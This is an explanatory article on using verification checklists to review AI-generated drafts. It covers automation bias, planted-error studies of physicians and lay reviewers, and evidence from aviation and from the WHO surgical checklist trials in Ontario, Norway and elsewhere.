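# Verification checklists for reviewing AI-generated outputs

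## What verification checklists are and why they are used on AI output

A verification checklist is a fixed list of checks that a reviewer carries out on a finished output before accepting it. The practice comes from aviation and surgery. Professionals now use it to decide whether AI-generated letters, diagnoses, code and plans can go out under their name.

Take a physician who is about to send an AI-drafted reply. The patient, a woman of 32 who takes a drug for acid reflux, has written that she is constantly nauseous. The draft tells her that the medication may take some adjustment in diet. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) gives this example, in which the physician dropped the advice about diet and asked whether there was any chance she was pregnant. It comes from research by Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician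 Edit This Draft?*, who compared model drafts with clinicians' own replies and did not use their models on live messages. Suppose, though, that such a draft did reach a physician's screen, with a short list beside it:

- The medicines and doses in the draft match the patient's chart.
- Each test result in the draft appears in the chart.
- The draft asks for whatever the clinician needs to know before giving advice.
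- The draft tells the patient when to call or come in.

Each line is an item that names one thing to check. The physician is the reviewer, who checks the output and is responsible for it. Completion is the share of items the reviewer marks as done, so ticking all four brings it to 100%. Execution is the share of items the reviewer actually checked, which can be much lower because ticking an item is quicker than opening the chart. Coverage is the share of actual errors that at least one item addresses. The error in the nausea draft is an omission, which means that something that should be in the output is missing. The items about medicines and test results would not expose it, but the item about questions might if the physician considers what the patient has not said.

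Ochsner Health, a hospital system in Louisiana, already requires a member of the care team to read each AI-drafted message before it is sent, according to the AMA's *Never terse, always on*. The US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) says clinicians are shifting from decision-makers to AI reviewers, and warns that people do not always review well or consistently. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. AHRQ links this bias to time pressure and high workload, which also lead hospitals to adopt drafting tools.

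Some people come to trust AI output quickly. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of an AI system for literature reviews, 22 of 63 participants reported high trust in the generated summaries without further human checking, after only a short session with the system. Yet many people know that AI makes mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025, and 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Respondents disliked general warnings about mistakes and were more receptive to guidance on checking results. A checklist is a specific form of such guidance, but the survey measured only what people said, so it doesn't show whether a checklist helps them find more errors.

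### Two ways of using a list

*The Checklist* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2013) describes two ways aircrews use checklists. They can call out each item, act on it and report the result before moving to the next, or they can set up the aircraft from memory and then use the list to verify that every step happened. The surgeon Atul Gawande's book *The Checklist Manifesto* (2009) calls the first method READ-DO and the second DO-CONFIRM. According to Grossi's reading notes on the book, titled *the checklist manifesto*, READ-DO suits emergencies and procedures in which the order of steps is critical, while DO-CONFIRM lets skilled people work in their own way.

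Airline pilots mostly configure the aircraft from memory, following set procedures, and then use the checklist as a backup. Dismukes and Berman (2010) observed this from the jumpseat for NASA and described it in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*. They also saw crews skip the pass from memory and work straight from the list. The aircraft may still end up in the right configuration, but the crew has gone through it only once instead of twice, as the procedure requires.

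Reviewing an AI draft resembles DO-CONFIRM, because the work is complete before the checklist is used. But a pilot who confirms a flap setting has just moved the flaps or sat next to the person who did, while a physician reviewing an AI draft did not write it. AHRQ cites the generation effect, in which people remember what they produce themselves better than what they merely read, and suggests that clinicians who leave their notes to automatic scribes may recall less about their patients. A reviewer of AI output therefore has less in memory to compare the draft against, so the checklist items must require checking it against the chart and the patient's message.

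### Origins in the cockpit and the operating room

The cockpit checklist became prominent because of an accident. On October 30, 1935, at Wright Field in Ohio, Boeing's Model 299, a four-engine bomber that the US Army Air Corps was evaluating, pitched up after take-off, stalled and burned. Two of the five men aboard died of their injuries. An internal lock had held the elevator, the tail surface that raises and lowers the nose. Air Corps personnel responded with checklists for take-off, flight, before landing and after landing. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, they had recognised that the limiting factor was human memory, not the size of the aircraft. The idea was older than the crash. US Army regulations of 1911 required a pilot and a mechanic to inspect the aeroplane independently before every flight, and in 1918 the commander of a British squadron wrote a set of checks for the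 Bristol Fighter that was close to the modern form. But written lists were used only in scattered places, and in 1937 the Royal Air Force still required its pilots to memorise the drill.

Surgery adopted the idea seventy years later. The World Health Organization began a project on safer surgery in 2007 and developed a 19-item Surgical Safety Checklist, whose three phases mirror take-off, cruise and landing, according to *Implementation of the Surgical Safety Checklist in Switzerland*. Boston University's *Medical Advice from Atul Gawande* describes three pauses that take about two minutes in total. Before anaesthesia, the team confirms the patient's identity, the incision site, the procedure and consent. Before the incision, team members give their names and roles. Before the patient leaves the room, the team confirms the procedure and reviews the main concerns for recovery. According to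 *Implementation of World Health Organization behaviorally anchored rating scale and checklist utilization*, the checklist was launched in 2008 to help teams recall information they might forget and to get them to communicate. Only the help with memory applies to a physician reviewing a draft alone, which is a reason for caution in using results from operating rooms as evidence about AI review.

### Checklists as cognitive forcing functions

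According to dual-process theory in psychology, people make most decisions by fast, automatic shortcuts and seldom switch to slow, deliberate reasoning, because it takes effort. Besides jogging the memory, a checklist can act as a cognitive forcing function, a device that interrupts the fast process at the moment of decision and pushes the person to think the case through.

The concept comes from medicine. *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003) argued that cognitive errors underlie most diagnostic errors in emergency departments and that clinicians could learn strategies to prevent them, some universal and some specific to a known pitfall. *Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) later described strategies of varying force. The strongest make the wrong action impossible. For example, a nurse cannot give concentrated potassium by mistake on a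 ward that does not stock it. Explicit if-then rules are weaker, and the weakest strategies only encourage the right action. A checklist can fall almost anywhere in this range. A checklist beside a draft is only encouragement if the physician can send the draft without ticking any boxes. Software that blocks sending until the physician has typed in the dose from the chart is closer to a constraint.

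In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea of cognitive forcing functions to AI assistance. They list checklists as one example, along with diagnostic time-outs and asking a person to rule out an alternative, but they tested other designs. The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one, using advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. One group had to decide before seeing the advice and could then revise their answer. Another waited 30 seconds for the advice, and a third saw it only if they clicked a button.

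These three designs reduced overreliance (following the AI when it is wrong) compared with designs that showed the advice and an explanation at once, but they did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. This is only indirect evidence for checklists. It supports the idea that interrupting quick acceptance helps, but it comes from a task in which laypeople chose from menus rather than checked a page of text.

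The evidence from medicine is also mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* cites a study in which a mnemonic checklist improved medical students' diagnoses in case scenarios, and another in which training in forcing strategies did not reduce students' errors. These results would fit the view, which Buçinca and colleagues take from the medical literature, that help at the moment of decision does more than prior instruction. However, two studies of students are not enough to settle the question.

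### What an item needs in order to catch an error

A checklist item can catch an error only if it addresses that error, the reviewer carries it out, and carrying it out can reveal the error. If any of these conditions is not met, the error gets through, even if the reviewer pauses at every item and ticks it.

The writer of a checklist decides which errors its items address, and a shorter list covers fewer of them. Grossi notes that Gawande's team left fire prevention checks off the surgical checklist to keep it manageable. A surgical team could therefore complete every item correctly and still miss a leaking oxygen line.

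Failures in carrying out a checklist are harder to notice. One lapse that Dismukes and Berman recorded in airline cockpits was "responding without looking", in which a pilot answers a checklist item without looking at the instrument. *Usable Is Not Enough* makes the same point about AI, that a checkpoint people click through gives the appearance of oversight without the substance.

A check must be able to reveal the error, which is the easiest requirement to overlook. The Model 299 illustrates this. *Model 299 Crash* (1935), from the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, gives the investigating board's findings, which leave three explanations open: nobody tried to release the elevator lock, the pilot pressed the handle only part of the way, or he pressed it fully and the mechanism failed to disengage. Forgetting is therefore only one possible cause, and this matters for how an item is worded.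 If the mechanism was at fault, a conscientious pilot could press the handle, report the lock released and still take off with a locked elevator. An item that has someone watch the elevator while the pilot moves the controls would expose the lock whatever the cause.

Reviewers of AI output can make the same mistake when they check an answer against the wrong thing. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) gave people different aids for verifying AI-generated answers: passages retrieved from the source, an explanation written by a language model, or just the source PDF. People worked faster with the passages or the explanations than with the PDF alone, but the explanations also made them rely more on the answers and miss more of the wrong ones. The study suggests that sending people to the whole source may give higher accuracy for complex checks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes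 workflows in which more diligence would not help, because the reviewer sees too little or has no practical way to verify the work.

### What differs when the author is an AI system

All of this also applies when a supervisor signs a junior colleague's letter, but an AI author changes which errors are likely and how easily a reader notices them.

AI text is fluent whether or not its content is right, so clumsy wording no longer warns the reader of weak understanding. AI can "sound like a doctor but not think like one", Sarah Preum, one of the researchers on the patient-message study, told Dartmouth. Seegmiller and colleagues used an automatic classifier to sort the contents of replies into themes. Clinicians offered a medical assessment in 34% of their replies, while three small language models without special adaptation did so in 89% of their drafts. Treatment plans appeared in 19% of the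 clinicians' replies and 82% of the models' drafts. The drafts included more medical-sounding content than the clinicians thought the messages needed.

The drafts lacked questions. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of replies and about medication in 30%, while the unadapted models did so in 2% and 5% of drafts. A missing question is harder to notice than a wrong dose, because only a reader who already has an idea of what the reply should contain will see that it is missing. A checklist item can supply that idea to the reader, and the prompt can supply it to the model. Adding descriptions of the eight themes to the prompt raised the same models' rate of symptom questions to 26% of drafts. These models had only about eight billion parameters and were far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026, so the size of the gap today is uncertain.

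Deciding what counts as an omission is also harder than it looks from a list. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, they estimated that it would have reduced editing by only 24%. Agreement was especially low on contingency plans, which tell patients what to do if things change. Some clinicians thought that such plans burden patients more than they help, and would presumably object to the last item on the physician's list above.

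A language model can also invent sources, producing a reference with a plausible author, journal and year for a publication that doesn't exist. Close reading won't reveal this, so the reviewer has to look the work up. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) therefore has students verify every generated reference individually by default. For other tasks, it advises them to fit their effort to each tool's known failures, on the grounds that uniform checking wastes time where the tool is reliable.

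Reviewers have little time because AI produces drafts quickly and people still have to read them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) studied 75 health professionals at a New York health system where the software drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that received no response. The professionals used 19.4% of the drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* summarises another study, in which physicians with access to AI drafts spent more time reading, saved no time on replying and sent longer replies. Timothy Burdick, a family physician who worked on the Dartmouth research, guesses that drafts will bring a substantial benefit only once physicians edit less than 30% of the content. Checking a draft against a checklist also takes time, so each item reduces the time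 that the draft saves.

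## How many errors reviewers of AI output miss without a checklist

Whether a checklist is worth the time it takes depends on how many errors reviewers would catch without one. Since 2025, several experiments have measured this directly on AI output. But the studies of professionals are small, and the large studies had lay reviewers do fairly simple tasks.

### How planted errors measure detection

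In ordinary work nobody knows how many errors a batch of AI drafts contains, so nobody can work out what share a reviewer caught. Researchers get round this by planting known errors in some of the outputs, mixing these with sound outputs, and giving the whole set to reviewers without saying which is which. They then calculate the detection rate, which is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of sound outputs the reviewer marks as wrong or changes.

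A reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect detection rate and be no use to anyone, so a study needs both figures. Some studies combine them into accuracy, the share of all outputs that the reviewer handles correctly. If p is the share of outputs that are flawed, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then:

accuracy = p × d + (1 − p) × (1 − f)

Accuracy therefore depends on how many errors the researchers planted. A reviewer who catches half the errors and wrongly rejects a fifth of the sound outputs scores 65% when half the outputs are flawed and 77% when a tenth are, although the reviewing is no better.

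### Physicians reviewing drafts and diagnoses

The experiment closest to the case of the physician with the nauseous patient is a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to edit and send. Four drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists. One misspelled a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

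The 20 physicians in PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* missed the errors in two thirds of the flawed drafts on average, and only one physician corrected all four drafts. For each flawed draft, epocrates reports, 13 to 15 physicians failed to deal adequately with the error. Seven to nine (35% to 45%) sent the draft without any edit. At least four physicians therefore edited each draft but left the error in, so a hospital should not take edits as proof of careful review.

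With so few physicians, the miss rate for any single error is imprecise. Thirteen misses out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 41% and 85%. The average is more precise, but it covers only four errors.

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual resources. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians scored each participant's diagnostic reasoning without knowing which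 group the participant was in.

The group given only sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group given flawed advice in half of its cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If both groups did equally well on the cases with sound advice, the loss on the flawed cases was about twice the unadjusted difference, or some 23 points in the score and 29 in the leading diagnosis. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some of the second group may never have seen the errors.

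The trial measured the quality of diagnoses, not how often physicians caught AI errors. A physician can distrust a bad recommendation and still reach the wrong diagnosis. Every group worked with AI and had taken the course, so the results don't show whether flawed advice is worse than none or whether the training reduced the damage. They do show that 20 hours of training did not prevent it.

Experience seems to offer some protection against wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5%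 among very experienced ones. Each suggestion was a single category rather than a page of text, so the result applies only loosely to reviewing drafts.

### Lay reviewers

In the largest of these experiments, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (*Bias in the Loop*, 2025) had 2,784 members of the public in the United States check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table, a figure the AI had supposedly extracted from it, and a question asking whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and modelled the wrong ones on mistakes that language models make in this task.

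Everyone checked ten tables. The design was factorial, meaning that the researchers varied several conditions at once in every combination, so that the whole sample could serve to estimate the effect of each. They varied three things, which gave eight groups:

- The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong.
- Participants who rejected a figure either had to type in the right one or did not.
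- Participants either could or could not earn a bonus for being among the most accurate tenth.

Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and four of those seven suggestions were wrong. Participants handled about two thirds of the seven correctly, compared with the 57% they would have scored by rejecting every suggestion without looking. Neither the bonus nor the early run of right or wrong suggestions made a meaningful difference. People who were sceptical of AI let fewer errors through, but they also rejected more correct figures.

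Participants who had to supply the correct figure rejected fewer suggestions overall, missing more errors but raising fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Beck and colleagues interpret the drop in rejections as people avoiding effort. Whatever the reason, people were less willing to find a fault when only finding one meant extra work. A checklist that asks for an explanation only when something is wrong would create the same incentive, which could be avoided by asking the reviewer to copy the value from the source every time.

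A more recent figure comes from *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026), which tested Engage-to-Unlock, a system that withholds AI-written text until the user has begun to form an argument. Participants wrote an essay from four source summaries and then, without AI help, judged eight AI-generated passages based on the same summaries. Four of the passages either misrepresented the evidence or drew a conclusion it did not support.

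The baseline group is the 98 people who wrote with an ordinary chatbot. They caught and correctly classified 38.3% of the flaws. Since they correctly classified 78.1% of the flaws they caught, they must have caught about 49% of all flaws. The rate was the same across all 398 participants, including those who had written without AI. Overall accuracy of 62% to 66% implies that participants also rejected, or were unsure about, roughly a fifth of the sound passages. Participants knew they had to judge the passages and had the sources in front of them. The chatbot group spent nearly three minutes on each 150-word passage, which is probably more than a busy professional would spend on a routine message.

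### Which errors get through

Averages like these combine very different rates for different kinds of error. Participants in the emissions experiment caught 82% of the suggestions with mistaken digits or spelling, and about 77% of those that gave a real figure from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught 31% of the errors that required them to apply the definition of a valid figure. Only 21% accepted one correct suggestion that looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with the two ways of counting emissions from purchased power. Each of these rates comes from very few tables, but the gap is wide.

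The rules for a valid figure were at the bottom of every screen, so having a rule in view is not enough to make people apply it. Participants spent about as long on wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds), which suggests that the errors did not make them stop and think.

Spelling errors still need checking, since at least 13 of Biro's 20 physicians let the misspelled medicine through. People doing the emissions screen saw a single figure beside its source and had to judge whether it was right, much as they would with a checklist item. The physicians had to read a whole message, with nothing directing them to the medicine's name. This comparison is only suggestive because the people and materials differed, but an item that directs reviewers to each medicine seems worth including even though the check is easy.

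In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) observed ten scientists as they judged AI answers to questions about papers they had written. The scientists readily noticed wrong or incomplete answers but overlooked subtle inventions and faulty citations. The researchers' classification of 20 error patterns appeared to help them find these, but the study had no comparison group, so looking a second time may have helped just as much. It is plausible that experts would miss such errors, because authors check claims against memory, which is little help in deciding whether a reference is real.

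Omissions are the most disputed category of error. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that a lawyer can check a fabricated citation against a legal database, but nothing in a draft points to the controlling case it left out. On this view, reviewing the draft is not enough even in principle, because the reviewer can find the gap only by redoing the work. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in three audits of AI-written clinical notes.

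The evidence does not show that human reviewers miss omissions more often than other errors. Fox and colleagues found that language models used as reviewers detect additions and alterations fairly well and omissions hardly better than chance, but note that physicians in a planted-error study by Biro and colleagues caught omissions about as often as objective errors. The scientists noticed incomplete answers about their own work. A physician who knows the signs of ketoacidosis can see that a reply about stomach viruses lacks a warning about it, and five of the 20 did. The legal argument is strongest for a reviewer who doesn't already know what the output should contain, such as a lawyer working outside their field.

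A checklist for such a reviewer has to list what the output should contain. To catch conceptual errors, it must have the reviewer apply the rule to the case. Even experts need an item for checking references.

### What people report about their own checking

Survey results are more reassuring. Kelley and colleagues asked US survey respondents whether they check the results of generative AI, and 890 gave usable free-text answers. Three quarters said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who always do, while 24% said they rarely or never do. A quarter of the 890 mentioned comparing the output with other sources.

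It is hard to infer a detection rate from this. "Checking" can mean anything from opening the original source to rereading the answer, and people may describe themselves as more careful than they are. About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues observe that people with this habit may skip verification when an output contains only errors they would not notice.

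People also cannot report errors they never noticed. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had encountered hallucinations (content that a model invents), 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. One of them wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected." More than half of those who had encountered hallucinations said they recognised them mainly by the poor quality of the content, a sign that is absent when an error is well written.

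The physicians in Biro's study missed most of the flawed drafts, yet after the session 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

### What planted errors cannot show

The usual objection to these experiments is that they contain too many errors, since few professionals would keep using a tool that was wrong so often. In Qazi's trial, half of the misled group's cases were flawed, as were half of the passages in the essay study and four of the seven scored suggestions in the emissions experiment. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 physicians, put errors into three of six cases.

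Biro's proportion, four of 18 drafts (22%), is easier to defend. *One note in three* (2026) found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes that three commercial AI scribes produced from the same 142 consultations. The figure drops to 24.8% without invented identity details and dates, which a patient record would normally supply. Notes differ from messages, and a failure in a note may be minor, but these rates are no lower than Biro's.

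Reviewers may miss a larger share of errors than the experiments indicate when errors are rare. Biro and colleagues suggest that their physicians grew less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound, and a more reliable system would give reviewers even less reason to stay alert. False alarms would also make up a larger share of what reviewers flag. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 drafts are flawed and reviewers perform like the participants in the essay study, catching half of the errors and doubting a fifth of the sound drafts. They would catch 25 errors and raise 190 false alarms, each of which takes time to resolve.

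Detection rates also depend largely on which errors researchers choose to plant. Participants in the emissions experiment would have caught a much smaller share if more of the errors had been conceptual and fewer had been wrong digits. An overall detection rate therefore applies to a particular set of errors and is weak evidence about reviewers in general. Planted errors can also leave fewer traces than real ones. When Fox and colleagues built clinical notes with known omissions, 32% of the facts they mapped appeared in more than one place. They tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact, and only 71 of the results passed verification. Most of the others failed because the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally. Real omissions often leave such traces, which might alert a careful reader to the problem or lead a hasty one to assume that nothing is missing.

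Finally, nobody's health depended on the simulated replies. Physicians might be more careful with real patients, but they also work under pressures that a short experiment leaves out. The registration of Qazi's trial, reposted by Veeva as *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists fatigue during long shifts among the factors behind automation bias. In practice, unlike in a simulation, a missed error may still be caught before it causes an injury, for example when a pharmacist queries a misspelled medicine or a worried parent calls again.

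## Whether checklists reduce harm: outcome studies in surgery

The strictest test of a checklist is whether it reduces harm, because not every error a reviewer misses hurts someone. Researchers have run this test on a large scale in surgery, though with teams rather than lone reviewers.

### What the surgical checklist asks

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) includes the version of the World Health Organization's checklist that the study tested. The surgical team answers it aloud. Some items check a fact that someone in the room can see or look up, and others require team members to talk to each other.

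| Pause | Items that check a fact | Items that make the team talk |
|---|---|---|
| Before anaesthesia | Identity, site, procedure and consent; site marked; pulse oximeter working; allergies known; airway risk assessed; fluids ready if heavy bleeding is likely | None |
| Before the incision | Identity, site and procedure again; antibiotics given within the last 60 minutes; scans on display | Names and roles; the surgeon's critical steps, expected duration and blood loss; the concerns of anaesthesia and nursing staff |
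| Before the patient leaves | Name of the procedure; needle, sponge and instrument counts; label on the specimen | Equipment problems; main concerns for recovery |

Some items on a surgical checklist catch errors, such as a sponge count that comes up one short. Other items prompt staff to share information, as when a surgeon warns that the patient may bleed heavily and the anaesthetist then knows what to prepare for. In AHRQ's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), Leape, a former surgeon and a pioneer of patient safety research, says the real point of the list is to make everyone in the room feel responsible for safety.

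Palm and Braut (2024), in *Obstacles to using the safe surgery checklist*, interviewed 14 doctors and nurses at two Norwegian hospitals and found them sharply divided over having team members introduce themselves. Some said introductions disturb the work when colleagues already know each other, and younger nurses found it hard to ask experienced doctors for them. Staff also wanted answers to the factual items to include details, such as the time and dose of the antibiotic, instead of just yes or no.

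### The eight-hospital study

Haynes and colleagues followed 3,733 patients at eight hospitals, from Toronto to Ifakara in Tanzania, before the hospitals adopted the checklist, and 3,955 afterwards. The share who had a major complication in hospital within 30 days of surgery fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and the share who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%.

The researchers also tracked six safety steps, such as checking the airway and counting sponges. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. Timely antibiotics rose from 56% to 83%, and surgical-site infections fell from 6.2% to 3.4%. At one hospital, timely antibiotics rose from 30% to 96% and infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The antibiotic check has the clearest link to patient outcomes, since the team asks about the antibiotic, someone gives it, and fewer wounds become infected.

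At another hospital, staff already carried out all six steps for 94% of patients, and that figure didn't change, but complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The hospital had no formal team briefings before the study, so the checklist items that prompt staff to talk to each other may explain the drop. The cause may equally have been some other change at the hospital.

### What a before-and-after comparison can attribute

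A before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of everything that changed between two periods. The eight hospitals introduced the checklist along with lectures, a training video, visits from the lead researchers and feedback on each hospital's weak points. Three hospitals also had to change where staff gave antibiotics, because patients on the wards often got them late. Readers can credit the whole programme with the improvement, but they cannot tell from the study how much the 19-item checklist would have achieved alone.

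Outcomes may also improve over time for unrelated reasons, or the second group of patients may be healthier. Haynes and colleagues guarded against both by finishing within a year and checking that the two groups had similar ages and operations. Staff may also have worked better because they knew they were being studied, which is called the Hawthorne effect. The results held whether or not an observer was in the room, but the staff knew about the programme either way.

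A comparison group would have helped, because if similar hospitals without the checklist had improved just as much over the same months, the improvement could not have been attributed to the checklist.

### Ontario after the mandate

In 2010 the government of Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared 109,341 operations at 101 hospitals before they adopted a checklist with 106,370 operations after. Each group covered three months, and the study left out the three months on either side of the change.

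Adjusted for differences between patients, the death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, even though hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations in spring 2010 and in at least 98% from then on.

The odds of death after adoption were 0.91 times the earlier odds (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). The interval rules out a reduction as large as the near-halving of deaths at the eight hospitals, but a reduction of up to a fifth remains possible.

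The figures for complications deserve less weight than those for deaths, which are much harder to miss. Ontario's administrative records showed surgical-site infections after 0.6% of operations, about a tenth of the rate that Haynes and colleagues found by following patients' charts. Ontario's many day-surgery patients probably explain part of the gap, but Urbach and colleagues accept that a change in complications may not have shown up in such records.

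### The case that the list does little

Later that year, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, defended the simplest explanation, that the early studies overestimated the checklist's effect. The reported effect was larger than the combined effect of the checklist's parts, and earlier research suggested that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of surgical deaths. North American hospitals had also required many of the steps for years, so the checklist could add little there. The eight-hospital study fits this last point fairly well, since the death rate at its four hospitals in rich countries fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance.

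Some favourable studies also have a selection problem. Teams tend to skip the list in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die. A June 2026 audit in Nepal, *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, found that staff had not filled it in for 38% of emergency operations. Studies that compare patients with and without a completed list are therefore comparing safer operations with riskier ones.

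At a Dutch hospital cited by Urbach and colleagues, teams completed the list fully in 39% of operations. Those patients' odds of death were less than a quarter of the odds for patients treated before the hospital adopted the list, while patients with partial or missing lists did no better than before. A two-minute conversation is unlikely to account for the whole reduction. This objection to comparing patients by whether their list was completed doesn't apply to Haynes and colleagues, who enrolled every eligible patient in turn, whether or not the team used the list.

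Selective publication adds to the bias. Six of Ontario's 101 hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting the checklist, and three had significantly more. Any of the six could have published its result as a success, but the other three would have been less likely to submit theirs to a journal.

### The case that Ontario had completion without execution

Atul Gawande, whose team helped develop the list, blamed the way Ontario introduced it. In *When checklists work and when they don't*, he compared the study to a drug trial in which nobody knows whether the patients took the drug. He noted that British hospitals had also reported almost universal use, but observers saw teams follow the critical elements in 9% of cases.

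Longwoods' *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!*, a reply to the Ontario study, adds that nobody audited Ontario's reports. Two of its four authors had led Toronto's part in the eight-hospital study. It says that even at Urbach's own hospital, colleagues had to remind some surgeons repeatedly to take the checklist seriously. If that was common, the Ontario study measured the effect of requiring hospitals to report checklist use rather than the effect of the checklist itself.

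Deaths did fall in places that invested more. In the BMJ debate *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019), Haynes and Gawande point to a 39% fall in surgical deaths during Scotland's patient safety programme, with no such change among patients who did not have surgery. In South Carolina, deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22% at hospitals that finished a voluntary programme of coaching and team training, but did not fall elsewhere in the state.

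Urbach and Justin Dimick reply that South Carolina as a whole showed no improvement and that hospitals that complete a voluntary programme differ from those that don't. Haynes and Gawande largely concede the second point, because teams able to improve are the most likely to use the list well. The Scottish comparison is stronger because it includes patients who did not have surgery, and their results show that hospital care was not improving everywhere. But the programme included more than the list, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement was due to the list.

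Two other criticisms of the Ontario study are weaker. Gawande says it measured results too early, but Haynes and colleagues started counting in the first week of use and still found a large drop. He replies that a few keen hospitals can adopt a list in weeks, while a whole province needs longer. The Longwoods article argues that low-risk day surgery masked the benefit. But among inpatients alone, the death rate fell from 1.71% to 1.58%, a relative drop of about 8%, roughly the same as for all patients.

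The Ontario results are therefore good evidence that ordering hospitals to use a checklist does not halve deaths. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of teams carrying out the checks, because nobody observed whether they did. The mandate was also rarely the only measure, since 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of special intervention or education programme.

### Later trials and reviews

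Randomised trials avoid some of these problems. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues introduced the checklist in five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals, one specialty at a time in random order. Specialties that had not yet started using it served as a comparison. Complications followed 19.9% of operations without the checklist and 11.5% of those in which teams used all three parts. The death rate fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could be due to chance.

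Urbach and Dimick object that this result leaves out operations in which teams skipped some or all of the list. Including them reduces the fall in complications only from 8.4 to 7.5 percentage points. A more serious weakness is that the lottery ordered only five specialties. Orthopaedics went first and supplied 55% of the operations with the list but only 33% of those without it. The researchers adjusted for this and still found a large effect. But urinary tract infections also halved, and none of the WHO's items deals with them, so either the list improved care in general or something else was changing too.

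*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, describes a second trial, in which researchers in India randomly assigned 700 patients to surgery with or without the checklist. Deaths and bleeding fell, but the overall complication rate did not. The surgical teams knew each patient's group and may have carried habits from the checklist group to the other, which would make the checklist look less effective than it is.

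The WHO checklist is also limited to the operating room, but many complications begin before the patient enters it or after they leave. *Clinical Efficacy of Combined Surgical Patient Safety System*, a non-randomised trial with 9,009 operations, tested extra checklists for those periods. Complications and emergency reoperations fell when hospitals added the preoperative checklist to the WHO one, while complications rose in a parallel comparison group of 9,678 operations.

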